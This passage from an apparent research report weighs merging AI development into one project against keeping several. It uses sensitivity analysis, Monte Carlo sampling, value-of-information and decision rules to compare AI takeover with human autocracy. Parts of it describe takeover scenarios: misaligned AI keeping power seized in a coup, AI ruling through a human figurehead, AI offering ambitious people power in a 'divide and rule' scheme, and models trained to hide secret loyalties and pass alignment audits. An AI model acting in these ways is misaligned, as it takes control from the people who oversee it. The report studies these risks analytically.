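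The type of project can matter more than the forecasts. The hurried national merger described earlier, with a = 0.05 and b = 1.5, has an a/b of about 0.03, so its break-even r is only 0.13 even if AI takeover is four times as likely as autocracy. The carefully divided international project, with a = 0.35 and b = 0.3, has an a/b of about 1.17. Even if autocracy is four times as likely as AI takeover, it still wins for anyone whose r is below 0.29.

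### The criticism of one-at-a-time analysis

Statisticians have long objected to varying one input at a time, and *How to Avoid a Perfunctory Sensitivity Analysis* gives a geometric proof that the method is inefficient, which Saltelli and colleagues repeat. If three inputs can each vary between 0 and 1, their possible combinations form a cube. An analyst who starts from the centre and moves one input at a time can reach the middle of each face but never a corner. All of these points lie within a sphere that touches each face and fills about half of the cube. With ten inputs, the corresponding sphere fills only 0.25% of the space, so the analyst leaves at least 99.75% of the combinations unexplored. With five inputs, as here, the sphere fills about 16%. The unexplored combinations matter because calculating the net benefit involves multiplying inputs, so the effect of changing one depends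 on the values of the others.

Saltelli and colleagues reviewed 280 highly cited papers on sensitivity analysis from 19 fields. In 34% of the papers, researchers varied inputs one at a time, and in 41% they varied them together. The rest had no sensitivity analysis or did not make the method clear. Medical researchers often simulated all the uncertainties together to find the spread of results, then varied inputs one at a time to rank them. They showed the ranking in a "tornado plot", a bar chart of the kind of figures in the table of thresholds above.

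The habit persists partly because single-input tests are easy to interpret, as only one input could have caused any change. Saltelli and colleagues also suggest that analysts avoid varying everything at once because the results may run from large losses to large gains, which the person who commissioned the analysis rarely wants to hear. Such a wide spread can tempt analysts to narrow the input ranges until the answer looks tidier.

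### Varying all five together

Monte Carlo sampling varies every input at once. A computer draws a random value for each input from a probability distribution, calculates the result, and repeats this thousands of times. The results show how often each option has the higher value and by how much.

Risk modellers already use the technique for AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) fits distributions to experts' uncertainty about each step towards a harm and combines them by Monte Carlo simulation. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) does this for nine cyberattack scenarios. Its results were generally more spread out for more capable AI, and none of its four risk factors alone explained the spread.

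The comparison between AI takeover and autocracy needs a distribution for each input. A lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of a quantity follows a bell curve, suits inputs that could be several times too high or too low. Suppose that the inputs are independent and that each range is a 90% interval, with a 5% chance of a value below it and 5% above. A lognormal quantity is always positive, so the range for *a* has to start above zero, here at 0.05.

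| Input | 90% interval | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| r | 0.1 to 1.5 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| m | 0.02 to 0.40 | 0.089 | 0.135 |
| c | 0.02 to 0.25 | 0.071 | 0.095 |
| a | 0.05 to 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| b | 0.1 to 2 | 0.45 | 0.68 |

Each mean is higher than its median because lognormal distributions have a long upper tail. Using these distributions assumes more than using the ranges alone. Few people who accept that b might be anywhere from 0.1 to 2 would also insist that its median is 0.45.

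Products and quotients of independent lognormal quantities are also lognormal, so exact formulas give most of the results that a simulation would approximate. Centralization wins in about 51% of draws, but a 90% interval for the quotient a·m/(r·b·c) is very wide, from about 0.05 to 21.

### Which inputs cause the uncertainty

Sobol indices divide the variance of a result, a measure of its spread, among the inputs. The first-order index of an input x is

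S = Var(E[y | x]) / Var(y),

where y is the result and E[y | x] is its average when x has a known value. As Saltelli and colleagues explain, the index is the proportion of the variance that would disappear, on average, if someone could fix x.

The calculation is simple for the logarithm of the quotient, because logarithms turn multiplication into addition:

ln[a·m/(r·b·c)] = ln a + ln m − ln r − ln b − ln c.

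When the inputs are independent, the variances of their five logarithms add up. Each standard deviation is ln(top/bottom)/3.29, since a 90% interval on a bell curve is 3.29 standard deviations wide. For b this is ln(20)/3.29, or 0.911, and its square is 0.829. The five squares add up to 3.325, so b accounts for 25% of the variance. The top of m's range is also twenty times the bottom, so m accounts for the same share.

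The index can also measure what drives a yes-or-no result. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) uses it this way, varying six inputs to see whether a model produces an "intelligence explosion", a rapid, self-reinforcing improvement in AI. The table applies first-order indices to the log quotient and, because that quantity is not of interest in itself, also to the yes-or-no verdict on centralization and the net benefit.

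| Share of variance | Log quotient | Verdict, yes or no | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| m | 25% | 16% | 7% |
| b | 25% | 16% | 16% |
| r | 20% | 13% | 12% |
| c | 18% | 11% | 10% |
| a | 12% | 8% | 3% |
| Combinations of inputs | 0% | 36% | 53% |

More than half of the variance in the net benefit comes from combinations of inputs, such as a high b with a high c, whose effect cannot be found by varying one input at a time. The chance of AI takeover, m, also falls from joint first to fourth in the ranking of inputs. The largest possible results are losses in which r, b and c are all high, so these three inputs contribute most to the spread in the net benefit, even though m is as uncertain as b.

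The rise in autocracy risk, b, ranks first or joint first in all three columns, so it is the best candidate for the most important input given these ranges. However, a narrower range for b would lower its share in every column.

### Why centralization wins half the time but loses on average

Centralization wins slightly more than half of the draws, yet its mean net benefit is about −0.012. Because the inputs are independent, the mean is easy to calculate from the means of the individual inputs:

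mean net benefit = 0.173 × 0.135 − 0.544 × 0.677 × 0.095 ≈ 0.0234 − 0.0349 ≈ −0.0116.

With medians instead of means, the benefit is 0.0126 and the cost is 0.0122, almost a tie. Switching from medians to means raises the cost more than the benefit because the cost is a product of three uncertain inputs and the benefit of only two, and each extra uncertain input lengthens the upper tail. The top 5% of draws exceed 0.08 for the benefit and 0.13 for the cost.

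Centralization is slightly more likely than not to be the better choice, but its average gain when it is better (0.026) is about half its average loss when it is worse (0.050). Someone who chooses by expected value should therefore keep several projects.

A lognormal distribution allows impossible probabilities, and in about 0.6% of draws the chance of autocracy under a single project is greater than 1. Impossible draws are not the main reason the mean is negative. Capping each probability at 1, and the cut in AI takeover risk at 100%, changes the mean only from −0.0116 to about −0.0105.

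The shape of the distributions matters more. With a uniform distribution over each 90% interval, the mean of b would be 1.05 and the mean of r would be 0.8. The mean net benefit would then be about −0.066, more than five times as bad.

The mean also depends on which loss serves as the unit. Setting the loss from AI takeover to 1 treats that loss as known and the badness of autocracy as uncertain. Someone might instead feel sure how bad autocracy would be but unsure whether an AI takeover would destroy much of the future's value or only a little. For them, the natural unit is the loss from autocracy, which makes the net benefit a·m/r − b·c. With the same distributions, its mean is about +0.020, so the expected-value verdict reverses. Centralization is still better in 51% of draws with either unit, because changing the unit never changes the sign of the net benefit in any draw. People who average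 over different views of r therefore need to say which loss they hold fixed. The remaining figures keep the loss from AI takeover at 1.

So far, every draw has had a positive a, which excludes the possibility that a merger provokes China into racing faster. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a is negative. Centralization loses in all of those cases, so its share of wins falls to 0.7 × 51%, or about 35%. If the negative values average −0.05, the mean net benefit falls to about −0.021. Being unsure whether a merger would improve or reduce safety weakens the case for it more than being very unsure how large the effect would be.

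### An earlier dispute over averages

The gap between a typical result and the mean has caused problems in AI forecasting before. "'Dissolving' AI Risk", a 2022 essay by Alex Bates, a health economist who writes online as Froolow, later won a third prize of $25,000 from Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. The judges noted that they did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

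Bates started with a model by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, in which a catastrophe requires six steps to happen in turn. He asked 42 people, 14 of whom considered themselves at least marginally expert, how likely each step was if the earlier ones had happened. He averaged the answers for each step and multiplied the averages, which gave an 18.7% chance that an out-of-control AI would permanently disempower humanity.

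He then borrowed a method from a paper on why humans have seen no signs of alien civilizations. A computer picked one respondent's answer at random for each of the six steps, multiplied the answers together, and repeated this 5,000 times. Just over half of the simulated worlds had a risk below 3%, and about 5% had a risk of at least 50%. According to Bates, this happens because a single very low answer makes the whole product low, and a very high answer cannot compensate, since multiplying by 100% leaves the product unchanged.

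His headline figure of 1.6% was the geometric mean of the odds, which gives a lot of weight to very low values. The ordinary mean of the same simulations was 9.65%. Several readers objected that bets and policy decisions require the ordinary mean. One imagined a gamble whose chance of winning is equally likely to be 1% or 49%. The right probability for a bettor is 25%, but the geometric mean of the odds gives about 9%.

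Another reader pointed out that the simulation was unnecessary for finding the ordinary mean. If the answers are independent, the simulated mean has to approach the product of the mean answers to each question, which Bates then calculated as 9.74%. This differs from his original 18.7% because the answers are averaged in a different way, not because of the extra uncertainty in the simulation.

The most serious objection was that a person's answers to different steps are not independent. A critic imagined one person who gives 10% for every step and another who gives 99%. Their overall estimates are one in a million and about 94%, so someone who trusts them equally should say 47%. A simulation mixes their answers, and a typical draw, with three from each person, gives about 0.1%, which neither believes. When Bates multiplied each real respondent's own answers together, the ordinary mean was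 17.3%, nearly twice the simulated figure. He accepted that dependence was the essay's biggest limitation, but thought the results would still skew towards low-risk worlds.

Extreme answers also mattered, since removing the highest and lowest tenth of answers to each question raised the geometric figure from 1.6% to around 7%. Other readers objected to the model itself, because AI might cause a catastrophe by routes that do not require all six steps. Bates agreed that the structure deserved a separate analysis. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that people contest both the structure of catastrophic scenarios and the values of key parameters. Sampling from distributions deals only with the values, so the objection to the structure remains.

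These choices would decide the comparison in the base case, where the threshold for m is 12.5%. Of Bates's four figures, which all come from the same 42 people, 18.7% and 17.3% are above the threshold and favour centralization, while 9.65% and 1.6% are below it and favour several projects.

### What it would be worth to know more

Bates concluded from his results that funders should put more effort into finding out whether the risk is high or low, especially whether people could stop an AI system that was trying to take over. The value of information measures how much such an effort could be worth. It is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before deciding, so a fact that could not change the decision has no value in this sense.

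On the lognormal assumptions, the mean net benefit is negative, so the best choice without further information is to keep several projects. This choice has a net benefit of zero by definition. Someone who learned all five inputs exactly would switch to a merger whenever its net benefit was positive and otherwise change nothing. The value of this perfect information is

E[max(0, a·m − r·b·c)] ≈ 0.013,

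which is worth as much as cutting the chance of AI takeover by 1.3 percentage points.

Learning one input works the same way, except that the other four are still uncertain, so they enter the calculation at their means. If the input learned is m, a merger becomes the better choice when 0.173·m exceeds 0.0349, which means m is above about 0.20.

| Learning only | Leads to a merger if it is | Chance of that | Value |
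|---|---|---|---|
| m | above 0.20 | 19% | 0.0054 |
| b | below 0.45 | 51% | 0.0054 |
| r | below 0.36 | 47% | 0.0045 |
| c | below 0.064 | 44% | 0.0040 |
| a | above 0.26 | 17% | 0.0028 |

Learning m and learning b are equally valuable for different reasons. Research on m would change the decision one time in five, when it showed a high risk of AI takeover, and a merger would then gain 0.029 on average. Research on b would change the decision about half the time, for an average gain of 0.011.

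The five values add up to 0.022, more than the value of knowing everything, because discoveries about different inputs often justify the same switch. Learning both m and b would be worth about 0.009, somewhat less than the sum of their separate values.

Real research would achieve less than this, since nobody will learn any of the inputs exactly. Some of the uncertainty about m reflects disagreements that are hard to settle with evidence. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes an attempt to understand these disagreements by bringing together 22 generalist forecasters and subject experts who disagreed about the danger AI poses to humanity over the next century. The badness ratio, r, is even harder to settle because it depends on moral views as well as facts. Waiting for answers could also do harm, since a later merger may have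 less time to reduce the risk of AI takeover.

People can influence b as well as research it, because the founders of a merged project can choose its safeguards, at least at first. If they could hold b at 0.3, the mean net benefit of a merger would rise from −0.012 to about +0.008, even with the other four inputs as uncertain as before. That improvement of about 0.02 is nearly four times the value of learning b, and larger than the value of learning all five inputs. But holding b at 0.3 would take stronger safeguards than any Forethought has seen.

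## How dependence between the inputs changes the result

The Monte Carlo calculation treated the five inputs as independent, but some of them share causes. For example, the difficulty of alignment affects both dangers, and a project's design affects both effect sizes. One danger can also displace the other, because a person who gains lasting control of the world may prevent an AI takeover that would otherwise have happened. The figures below are illustrative, as before.

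### Autocracies that prevent AI takeovers

In a 2025 online discussion of Forethought's report on coups, a commenter supposed that human takeover would destroy 10% of the future's value and AI takeover nearly all of it. A human takeover would end the race between developers, which the commenter regarded as the source of most of the risk of AI takeover. The commenter concluded that making human takeover more likely would be good as long as the chance of AI takeover was above 10%. This threshold assumes that human takeovers replace AI takeovers and futures with no takeover in proportion to how likely each is.

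The formula for the net benefit can include this effect. Centralization raises the chance of human autocracy by b·c. If a share s of these added autocracies would otherwise have been AI takeovers, the chance of AI takeover falls by s·b·c as well as by a·m. The net benefit becomes

a·m + s·b·c − r·b·c = a·m − (r − s)·b·c,

and setting it to zero gives

break-even r = a·m/(b·c) + s.

In the base case, 90% of futures with several projects do not end in autocracy, and AI takeover accounts for 15 of those 90 percentage points. If the added autocracies replace these futures at random, s is 15/90, or about 0.17. The break-even r then rises from 0.60 to about 0.77, and the net benefit rises from 0.005 to 0.013. If centralization has already cut the chance of AI takeover to 12%, s is 12/90 and the break-even r is 0.73.

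The commenter's 10% rule follows from setting a to zero. A merger that does nothing for safety is still worthwhile if s exceeds r, and under random replacement s equals m/(1 − c). With an r of 0.1 and a small c, m must therefore be above roughly 10% for the merger to be worthwhile. In the base case, anyone with an r below 0.17 would favour a merger even if it made AI no safer. Davidson leans towards an r above 1, and because s cannot exceed 1, an added autocracy is never good in itself on that view.

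### What a successful coup reveals

Lukas Finnveden, a research analyst at Redwood Research who co-wrote the report on coups, partly agreed with the commenter. He expects the remaining risk of AI takeover to be much lower after a successful coup, partly because the race within that country would be over. The coup would also be evidence about alignment, since AI systems capable of seizing a country would have done so on someone's instructions and then handed over power.

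The same evidence is a reason to think s is small. Finnveden argues that plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power, and could not easily use people to keep the systems in check, because most people would oppose the plot. Misaligned systems could therefore easily keep the power for themselves. If the systems handed power to the plotters instead, alignment was probably going well, and an AI takeover would have been unlikely even without the coup. Most successful coups would then replace futures that had neither an AI takeover nor a human autocracy.

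An invented example shows how much this could matter. Suppose alignment works in two-thirds of the futures that would not otherwise end in autocracy. AI takeover happens in 5% of the futures where alignment works and 40% of those where it fails, which averages 16.7%, as in the base case. If an added autocracy is ten times as likely in a future where alignment works as in one where it fails, 20 out of every 21 added autocracies replace futures with a 5% chance of AI takeover. Then s is (20 × 0.05 + 0.40)/21, or about 0.07, and the break-even r is 0.67.

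Another participant thought a coup would be weak evidence of successful alignment, because a misaligned AI might find it convenient to take over the United States through human leaders and keep using them while it gathered more power. The participant found it more convincing that a society that had failed to prevent a coup, which almost nobody wants, would probably have neglected alignment too, because some of the same precautions reduce both risks. If so, coups happen more often in futures where AI takeover was already likely, which raises s if the human rulers really stay in control.

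The participants also disagreed about whether a national coup would end the international race. Finnveden thought it might if the country had a big lead, because AI capable of a coup would probably soon be capable of defeating foreign rivals, and a leader willing to stage a coup at home would probably be willing to use it against them. He accepted that this would not work in a very tight race. The disagreement affects c more than s, since a purely national coup does not count as human autocracy.

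### Coup attempts that end in AI takeover

Human attempts to seize power could also cause AI takeovers. One participant pointed out that plotters might train AI systems to hide secret loyalties and pass alignment audits, deploy them without proper safeguards, or carry out an AI adviser's plans without fully understanding them. A misaligned AI could also "divide and rule" by offering ambitious people more power and gaining influence itself with each bargain. The participant believed the Spanish conquistadors had done something similar. The prospect of ruling the world, or of being ruled by a rival, would also give developers a stronger reason to race.

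If coup attempts cause more AI takeovers than autocracies prevent, s is negative and can no longer be a share. It is then the net number of AI takeovers prevented per added autocracy. In the base case, the verdict reverses if s is below −0.1, meaning more than one extra AI takeover for every ten added autocracies.

| Assumption | s | Break-even r | Net benefit at r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No effect on AI takeover | 0 | 0.60 | 0.005 |
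| Autocracies replace other futures at random | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.013 |
| Autocracies happen mostly where alignment works | 0.07 | 0.67 | 0.008 |
| As above, but coup attempts also cause one AI takeover per five added autocracies | −0.13 | 0.47 | −0.002 |

Finnveden also raised the case of a ruler who only seems to be in charge. After a coup, AI systems that were almost certain to end up in control might keep the human leader in place for a while because this was convenient in international politics. This report counts the case as AI takeover, though Finnveden noted that people could also call it human takeover and that the label would not change the practical risk.

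Mistaking such cases for human autocracy would make centralization look better than it is. Suppose a fifth of the added autocracies in the base case, or one percentage point of probability, are really AI takeovers with a human figurehead, and would otherwise have been futures with neither outcome. Their loss is 1 instead of 0.5, so the expected loss rises by 0.005, which cancels the net benefit.

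### Avoiding double counting

The share s belongs in the calculation only if the estimate of a leaves out pre-emption. An estimate of how much less likely AI takeover would be under a single project, all things considered, already includes any takeovers that a human ruler would prevent, so adding s would count them twice.

By contrast, the earlier estimate of a, made by multiplying separate mechanisms together, did not include pre-emption. If those mechanisms cut the chance of AI takeover by 3 percentage points and pre-emption cuts it by another 0.8, the total cut is 3.8 points, and a with pre-emption included is about 0.26. The net benefit is 0.013 whether pre-emption is counted in a or separately through s. Using the larger a and also adding s of 0.17 would count pre-emption twice and give 0.022.

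### Obedient AI and the two baseline risks

An AI system that ignores its operators might take over, but it would be a poor tool for a dictator. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, examine this tension between the risk of AI takeover and the risk that people use aligned AI to cause a catastrophe. They argue that people cannot carry out long plans with an AI system unless it is at least partly aligned with them. Their category of misuse covers more than human autocracy, including, for example, a biological attack by an ordinary user.

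Seizing power depends especially on reliable obedience. On AXRP, Davidson drew on a book in which Naunihal Singh argues that the plotters of a military coup succeed by convincing the armed forces that the coup has already succeeded. They seize radio stations and important buildings to make their claims look credible, and the lack of open resistance then makes the claims more convincing. Military robots that unexpectedly disobeyed could ruin this impression.

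Success at alignment may therefore lower m and raise c, which would make them negatively correlated. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not think this follows from the meaning of alignment. An AI system aligned with the interests of every being that matters morally would leave its operators nobody to exploit. A partly aligned system might not take over but still be too hard to control for its operators to use in a complicated plot. Partial alignment could also do little to prevent takeover but be enough for a catastrophic act of misuse.

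They also distinguish static from dynamic alignment. A statically aligned system shares its operators' goals now but might not if those goals changed. A dynamically aligned system adapts to such changes, so it is less likely to become misaligned but more useful to someone who later decides to seize power.

As noted earlier, doubt about how powerful AI will become moves m and c in the same direction, but disagreement about how hard alignment is would tend to move them in opposite directions.

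### Alignment techniques and misuse

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that some current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of misuse, because they give people fine control over a system's behaviour. Two examples are reinforcement learning from human feedback and constitutional AI, a similar method in which an AI model provides the feedback. Both can make a system more helpful and honest, and so more useful to someone with dangerous aims. Developers also train systems to refuse harmful requests, but users regularly find ways around the refusals, and a little further training can remove them.

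Representation engineering changes a system's behaviour by inserting patterns into its internal activity. Developers can use it to make a system more honest or less inclined to seek power, and anyone else with access to the weights can use it to do the opposite. Access to the weights is much harder to get than access to a chatbot, so for now only developers can use the technique unless someone steals or publishes the weights. The head of a merged project would have this access, so the restriction would not reassure anyone who thinks that person is the most likely to seize power.

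Corrigibility creates a similar problem. A system that lets people correct its goals also lets them replace good goals with bad ones. A highly capable system that resists misuse might be harder to turn against the public, but it would also be harder for developers to correct if its goals were wrong.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not conclude that researchers should abandon alignment. This fits the formula, under which a technique can be worthwhile even if it makes autocracy more likely. For example, if a new technique cuts the chance of AI takeover by a tenth and raises the chance of autocracy by a tenth, its benefit in the base case is 0.015 and its harm is 0.005, so it is worthwhile unless r is above 1.5. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also call their conclusions speculative and note that they cover only a few techniques in a field that changes quickly.

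They also suggest technical work that might avoid the trade-off. Robustness research tries to keep a system's behaviour stable on unfamiliar or hostile inputs, without specifying what that behaviour should be. It could prevent users from redirecting a system, although it might also preserve bad goals. AI control methods could also help, because they restrict what a system can do without making it more obedient.

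### Measures that lower both risks

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung are more optimistic about governance. They call measures that reduce one risk without increasing the other "uniform improvements". Their candidates include slowing dangerous development, independent risk assessments before release, clearer liability for harm, and requiring sellers of computing power to identify their customers. They think social measures affect misuse more than sudden AI takeover, since society could do little to restrain a sufficiently powerful system once someone had released it.

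Some social measures do involve a trade-off. More funding for alignment research could lower m and raise c, for the reasons above. Publishing the weights of powerful models would make them harder to keep aligned and easier for many people to misuse, but it would also help independent safety researchers and prevent a few people from having all the powerful AI.

The participant who warned about coup attempts also thought that most protections against coups would reduce the risk of AI takeover. Alignment audits can reveal both secret loyalties and misaligned goals, and good security makes it harder for plotters or AI systems to tamper with a model's weights. The participant was less sure about making developers disclose their capabilities, because someone who trusted one developer to win the race safely might fear that disclosure would hinder it.

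The participant's main exception was centralization, which they thought probably makes human takeover more likely and AI takeover less likely. Finnveden also warned people who consider human takeover only a tenth as bad as AI takeover to check how each protection against coups affects the risk of AI takeover.

A small reduction in both risks can lower the expected loss more than a merger would. In the base case, the expected loss with several projects is 0.200. Cutting m and c by 5% each would reduce this by 0.010, twice the net benefit of a merger, but it would not change which option is better, because m/c would stay the same.

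### Correlation between the two baselines

If a, b and r are fixed, a correlation between m and c does not affect the expected net benefit. Writing E for an average over the uncertainty,

E[a·m − r·b·c] = a·E[m] − r·b·E[c].

Only the average of each baseline matters, not which values occur together. The correlation does change the variance of the net benefit:

Var(a·m − r·b·c) = a²·Var(m) + (r·b)²·Var(c) − 2·a·r·b·Cov(m, c).

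The covariance, Cov(m, c), is positive if m and c tend to be high together and negative if one tends to be high when the other is low. A negative covariance increases the spread.

The table shows two cases in which m averages 0.15 and c averages 0.10. Each case has two equally likely possible worlds and uses the base-case values of a, b and r.

| | First world | Second world | Net benefit in each | Average |
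|---|---|---|---|---|
| m and c move in opposite directions | m = 0.05, c = 0.15 | m = 0.25, c = 0.05 | −0.0275 and +0.0375 | 0.005 |
| m and c move together | m = 0.05, c = 0.05 | m = 0.25, c = 0.15 | −0.0025 and +0.0125 | 0.005 |

Centralization is the better choice in both cases for someone who has to choose now. But finding out which world is real is much more valuable when the risks move in opposite directions. Someone who learned that the first world was real would then keep several projects and avoid a loss of 0.0275. This happens half the time, so the average gain is about 0.014, compared with only about 0.001 when the risks move together. A negative correlation is therefore a reason to study how hard alignment is before merging, if the delay does not do too much harm.

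### Correlation between an effect size and its baseline

A correlation between the cut in AI takeover risk, a, and the baseline risk, m, does change the expected net benefit, because the formula multiplies them. The average of a product is

E[a·m] = E[a]·E[m] + Cov(a, m).

Suppose two worlds are equally likely. Alignment is hard in one, so AI takeover is likely and a merger does little to prevent it, with m = 0.28 and a = 0.1. In the other, alignment is easy, so AI takeover is unlikely and a merger prevents a larger share of what risk there is, with m = 0.02 and a = 0.3. The averages are still 0.15 and 0.2, as in the base case. But the expected benefit is

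(0.1 × 0.28 + 0.3 × 0.02)/2 = 0.017,

instead of 0.030. The cost is still 0.025, so the net benefit falls from 0.005 to −0.008 and the verdict reverses. Centralization is at its most effective in the world where there is little risk to remove.

The opposite pairing would strengthen the case for a merger. If a is 0.3 when m is 0.28, and 0.1 when m is 0.02, the expected benefit is 0.043 and the net benefit is 0.018. This pairing could occur if AI takeover is likely mainly because developers are racing, since a merger might then remove much of the danger.

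The sign of the correlation therefore depends on why people are unsure about m. Suppose that part of m comes from haste and the rest from the difficulty of alignment, and that a merger removes 40% of the part from haste. If haste contributes 7.5 percentage points, a merger removes 3 points however much difficulty contributes. If difficulty is equally likely to contribute 2.5 or 12.5 points, m is 0.10 or 0.20, and a is 0.30 or 0.15 respectively. The averages of m and a are 0.15 and 0.225, and their product, 0.034, overstates the true benefit of 0.030. It is safer to ask directly how many percentage points of risk a merger would remove.

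### Existing concentration and the effect of a merger

The rise in autocracy risk, b, is probably smaller where the baseline, c, is high, as in the earlier example of one company dominating AI without a merger. In that example, the chance of autocracy is 15% if one project dominates, with or without a merger, and 5% if several stay close together. Suppose the chance that one project comes to dominate without a merger is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. At 20%, c is 7% and a merger adds 8 percentage points. At 80%, c is 13% and a merger adds only 2. The average increase is 5 points, which lowers expected value by 0.025 at an r of 0.5, so the net benefit stays at its base-case value of 0.005.

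Averaging b and c separately gives 0.65 and 0.10. Their product, 0.065, gives a cost of about 0.032 and a net benefit of −0.002, so ignoring the correlation between b and c would wrongly favour several projects. This correlation strengthens the case for a merger, but a negative correlation between a and m weakens it.

### How design links the two effect sizes

Good design may improve both effect sizes. Independent oversight, for example, could stop a project's leaders from neglecting safety and from misusing its AI, which would raise a and lower b. But a design choice can also improve one effect size and worsen the other. A project with enough authority to stop its rivals might reduce the risk of AI takeover more, but that authority would also be useful to a dictator.

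Suppose a good design and a bad one are equally likely. The good design has a = 0.3 and b = 0.2, and the bad one has a = 0.1 and b = 0.8. With the other inputs at their base-case values, the net benefits are 0.035 and −0.025, which average 0.005. If safety instead requires concentrated authority, one design might have a = 0.3 and b = 0.8, and the other a = 0.1 and b = 0.2. Both designs then have a net benefit of 0.005.

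The average is the same because a and b are in separate terms of the formula. The difference between the two cases matters to people who can inspect a design before agreeing to a merger. In the first case, accepting only the good design raises the expected net benefit to 0.0175, while in the second, inspecting the design does not raise it.

### What AI takeover risk implies about the badness ratio

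The badness ratio, r, is probably lower where m is high. If alignment is hard, a takeover is more likely, and the AI systems that take over are likely to have worse goals, as suggested in the discussion of Davidson's note.

With the loss from AI takeover set to 1, this correlation does not change the expected net benefit, because r and m are also in separate terms. But the loss from AI takeover is the quantity that varies, and setting it to 1 hides that. If L is the loss from AI takeover and H is the loss from autocracy, the net benefit is a·m·L − b·c·H.

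Suppose H is always 0.5, and alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy. If it is hard, m is 0.25 and L is 1.4. If it is easy, m is 0.05 and L is 0.6. The average m is 0.15 and the average L is 1. The expected benefit is 0.2 × (0.25 × 1.4 + 0.05 × 0.6)/2 = 0.038, so the net benefit is 0.013, compared with 0.005 when calculated from the average m and L. The badness ratio (H/L) is about 0.36 if alignment is hard and 0.83 if it is easy. An analyst who used these ratios but set L to 1 in both cases would find a net benefit of only about 0.0002, and would miss most of the reason to favour a merger.

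### The links in the Monte Carlo calculation

The table shows which correlations matter most by adding them one at a time to the lognormal distributions used earlier. Each correlation is 0.5 or −0.5 between the logarithms of the two inputs. The table also includes a correlation between r and b, because a badly governed project might both make a seizure of power more likely and attract worse rulers. The loss from AI takeover is again 1.

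| Link | Correlation | Mean net benefit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | −0.012 |
| a and m, if the difficulty of alignment is the main uncertainty | −0.5 | −0.017 |
| b and c | −0.5 | −0.001 |
| r and b | +0.5 | −0.027 |
| m and c | −0.5 | −0.012 |
| a and b | −0.5 | −0.012 |
| r and m | −0.5 | −0.012 |

Only dependence between inputs in the same term changes the mean. If the correlation between b and c were more negative than about −0.57, the mean would become positive, reversing the choice of someone who decides by expected value. The share of wins would not show this change, because centralization still wins in about 51% of draws in every row.

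Nobody has measured these correlations, and few people have useful intuitions about the correlation between two logarithms. It is easier to describe a few scenarios, choose all five inputs for each, and average the resulting net benefits. For instance, a scenario in which alignment is hard might have a high m, a low a, a low c and an especially bad AI takeover.

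## Choosing when no probabilities can be agreed

Averaging over the inputs, as the Monte Carlo calculation did, requires a probability distribution for each one, and few people would agree on all five. *Shaping the Next One Hundred Years* (Lempert, Popper and Bankes, 2003) calls a situation deeply uncertain if analysts do not know, or the parties to a decision cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities that go into it or how to value the outcomes. People disagree about all three in the case of centralization. Readers of Bates's essay disputed the structure of his model as well as its numbers, estimates of the risk from AI range from about 3% to 34%, and people with different moral views assign different badness ratios.

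Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing when no probabilities can be agreed, and two hypothetical worlds illustrate how the rules differ. World A is the base case with the baseline chance of AI takeover raised to m = 0.40. World B is the base case with b = 2, so centralization triples the risk of human autocracy.

| Expected loss | World A | World B |
|---|---|---|
| Several projects | 0.450 | 0.200 |
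| One project | 0.395 | 0.270 |

A merger lowers the expected loss by 0.055 in World A and raises it by 0.070 in World B. Someone who assigns probability p to World A and 1 − p to World B should favour a merger if p is above 0.56. The choice is harder when people cannot agree on p.

### Guarding against the worst case

The maxmin rule is to choose the option whose worst possible result is least bad. The largest loss is 0.450 with several projects and 0.395 with one, so centralization is the maxmin choice.

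*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) gives a more general version of the rule. It starts from a thought experiment by Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones, and another holds 100 balls in an unknown mixture of the two colours. A correct bet on the colour of a ball pays $100. Many people don't mind which colour they bet on but prefer to bet on the first urn. No single probability can explain this, because preferring the first urn for black implies that black has less than a 50% chance in the second, and preferring it for red implies the same about red, but the two chances must add up to 100%.

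Gilboa and Schmeidler's explanation is that people consider a whole set of probabilities possible and judge each bet by its lowest expected value. If the chance of black in the second urn could be anything from 30% to 70%, a bet on either colour is worth $30 at worst, compared with $50 for the first urn. In symbols, the value of an option f is

min over P in C of E_P[u(f)],

where C is the set of probability distributions the person considers possible, u measures how good each outcome is, and E_P is the average under the distribution P.

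They prove that people follow this rule exactly when their preferences meet certain conditions. Most are standard, but two are distinctive. Under "uncertainty aversion", a person who is indifferent between two options likes a random mixture of them at least as much as either. For example, tossing a coin to decide which colour to bet on gives a 50% chance of winning whatever is in the second urn. Under "certainty-independence", mixing two options with the same sure outcome never changes which of them a person prefers. Standard expected-utility theory also requires this for mixtures with uncertain outcomes, and so ignores the appeal of hedging.

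In the two-world example, the set C is a range of values for p. Every option does worse in World A than in World B, so the worst p is always the highest in the range, and the bottom of the range makes no difference. If the parties agree only that p is between 0.3 and 0.7, the expected losses at 0.7 are 0.375 with several projects and about 0.358 with one, so the rule selects a merger. If the range is 0.3 to 0.5, the losses at 0.5 are 0.325 and about 0.333, so it selects several projects. The simple maxmin rule, which admits every p from 0 to 1, gives World B no weight, even though a merger would do its damage there.

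### Minimizing regret

Minimax regret, a rule from the statistician Leonard Savage, compares each option with the best that was possible in the same world. As Lempert and colleagues write it,

regret of an option in a world = best performance of any option in that world − performance of this option in that world.

The rule picks the option with the smallest maximum regret.

| Regret | World A | World B | Largest |
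|---|---|---|---|
| Several projects | 0.055 | 0 | 0.055 |
| One project | 0 | 0.070 | 0.070 |

Minimax regret therefore picks several projects, the opposite of maxmin's choice. Lempert and colleagues also describe relative regret, which divides each regret by the best attainable result, because falling $100 short matters more to someone who could have earned $200 than to someone who could have earned $1 million. Here, dividing by the lowest attainable loss gives a maximum relative regret of 14% for several projects and 35% for one, which strengthens the case for several.

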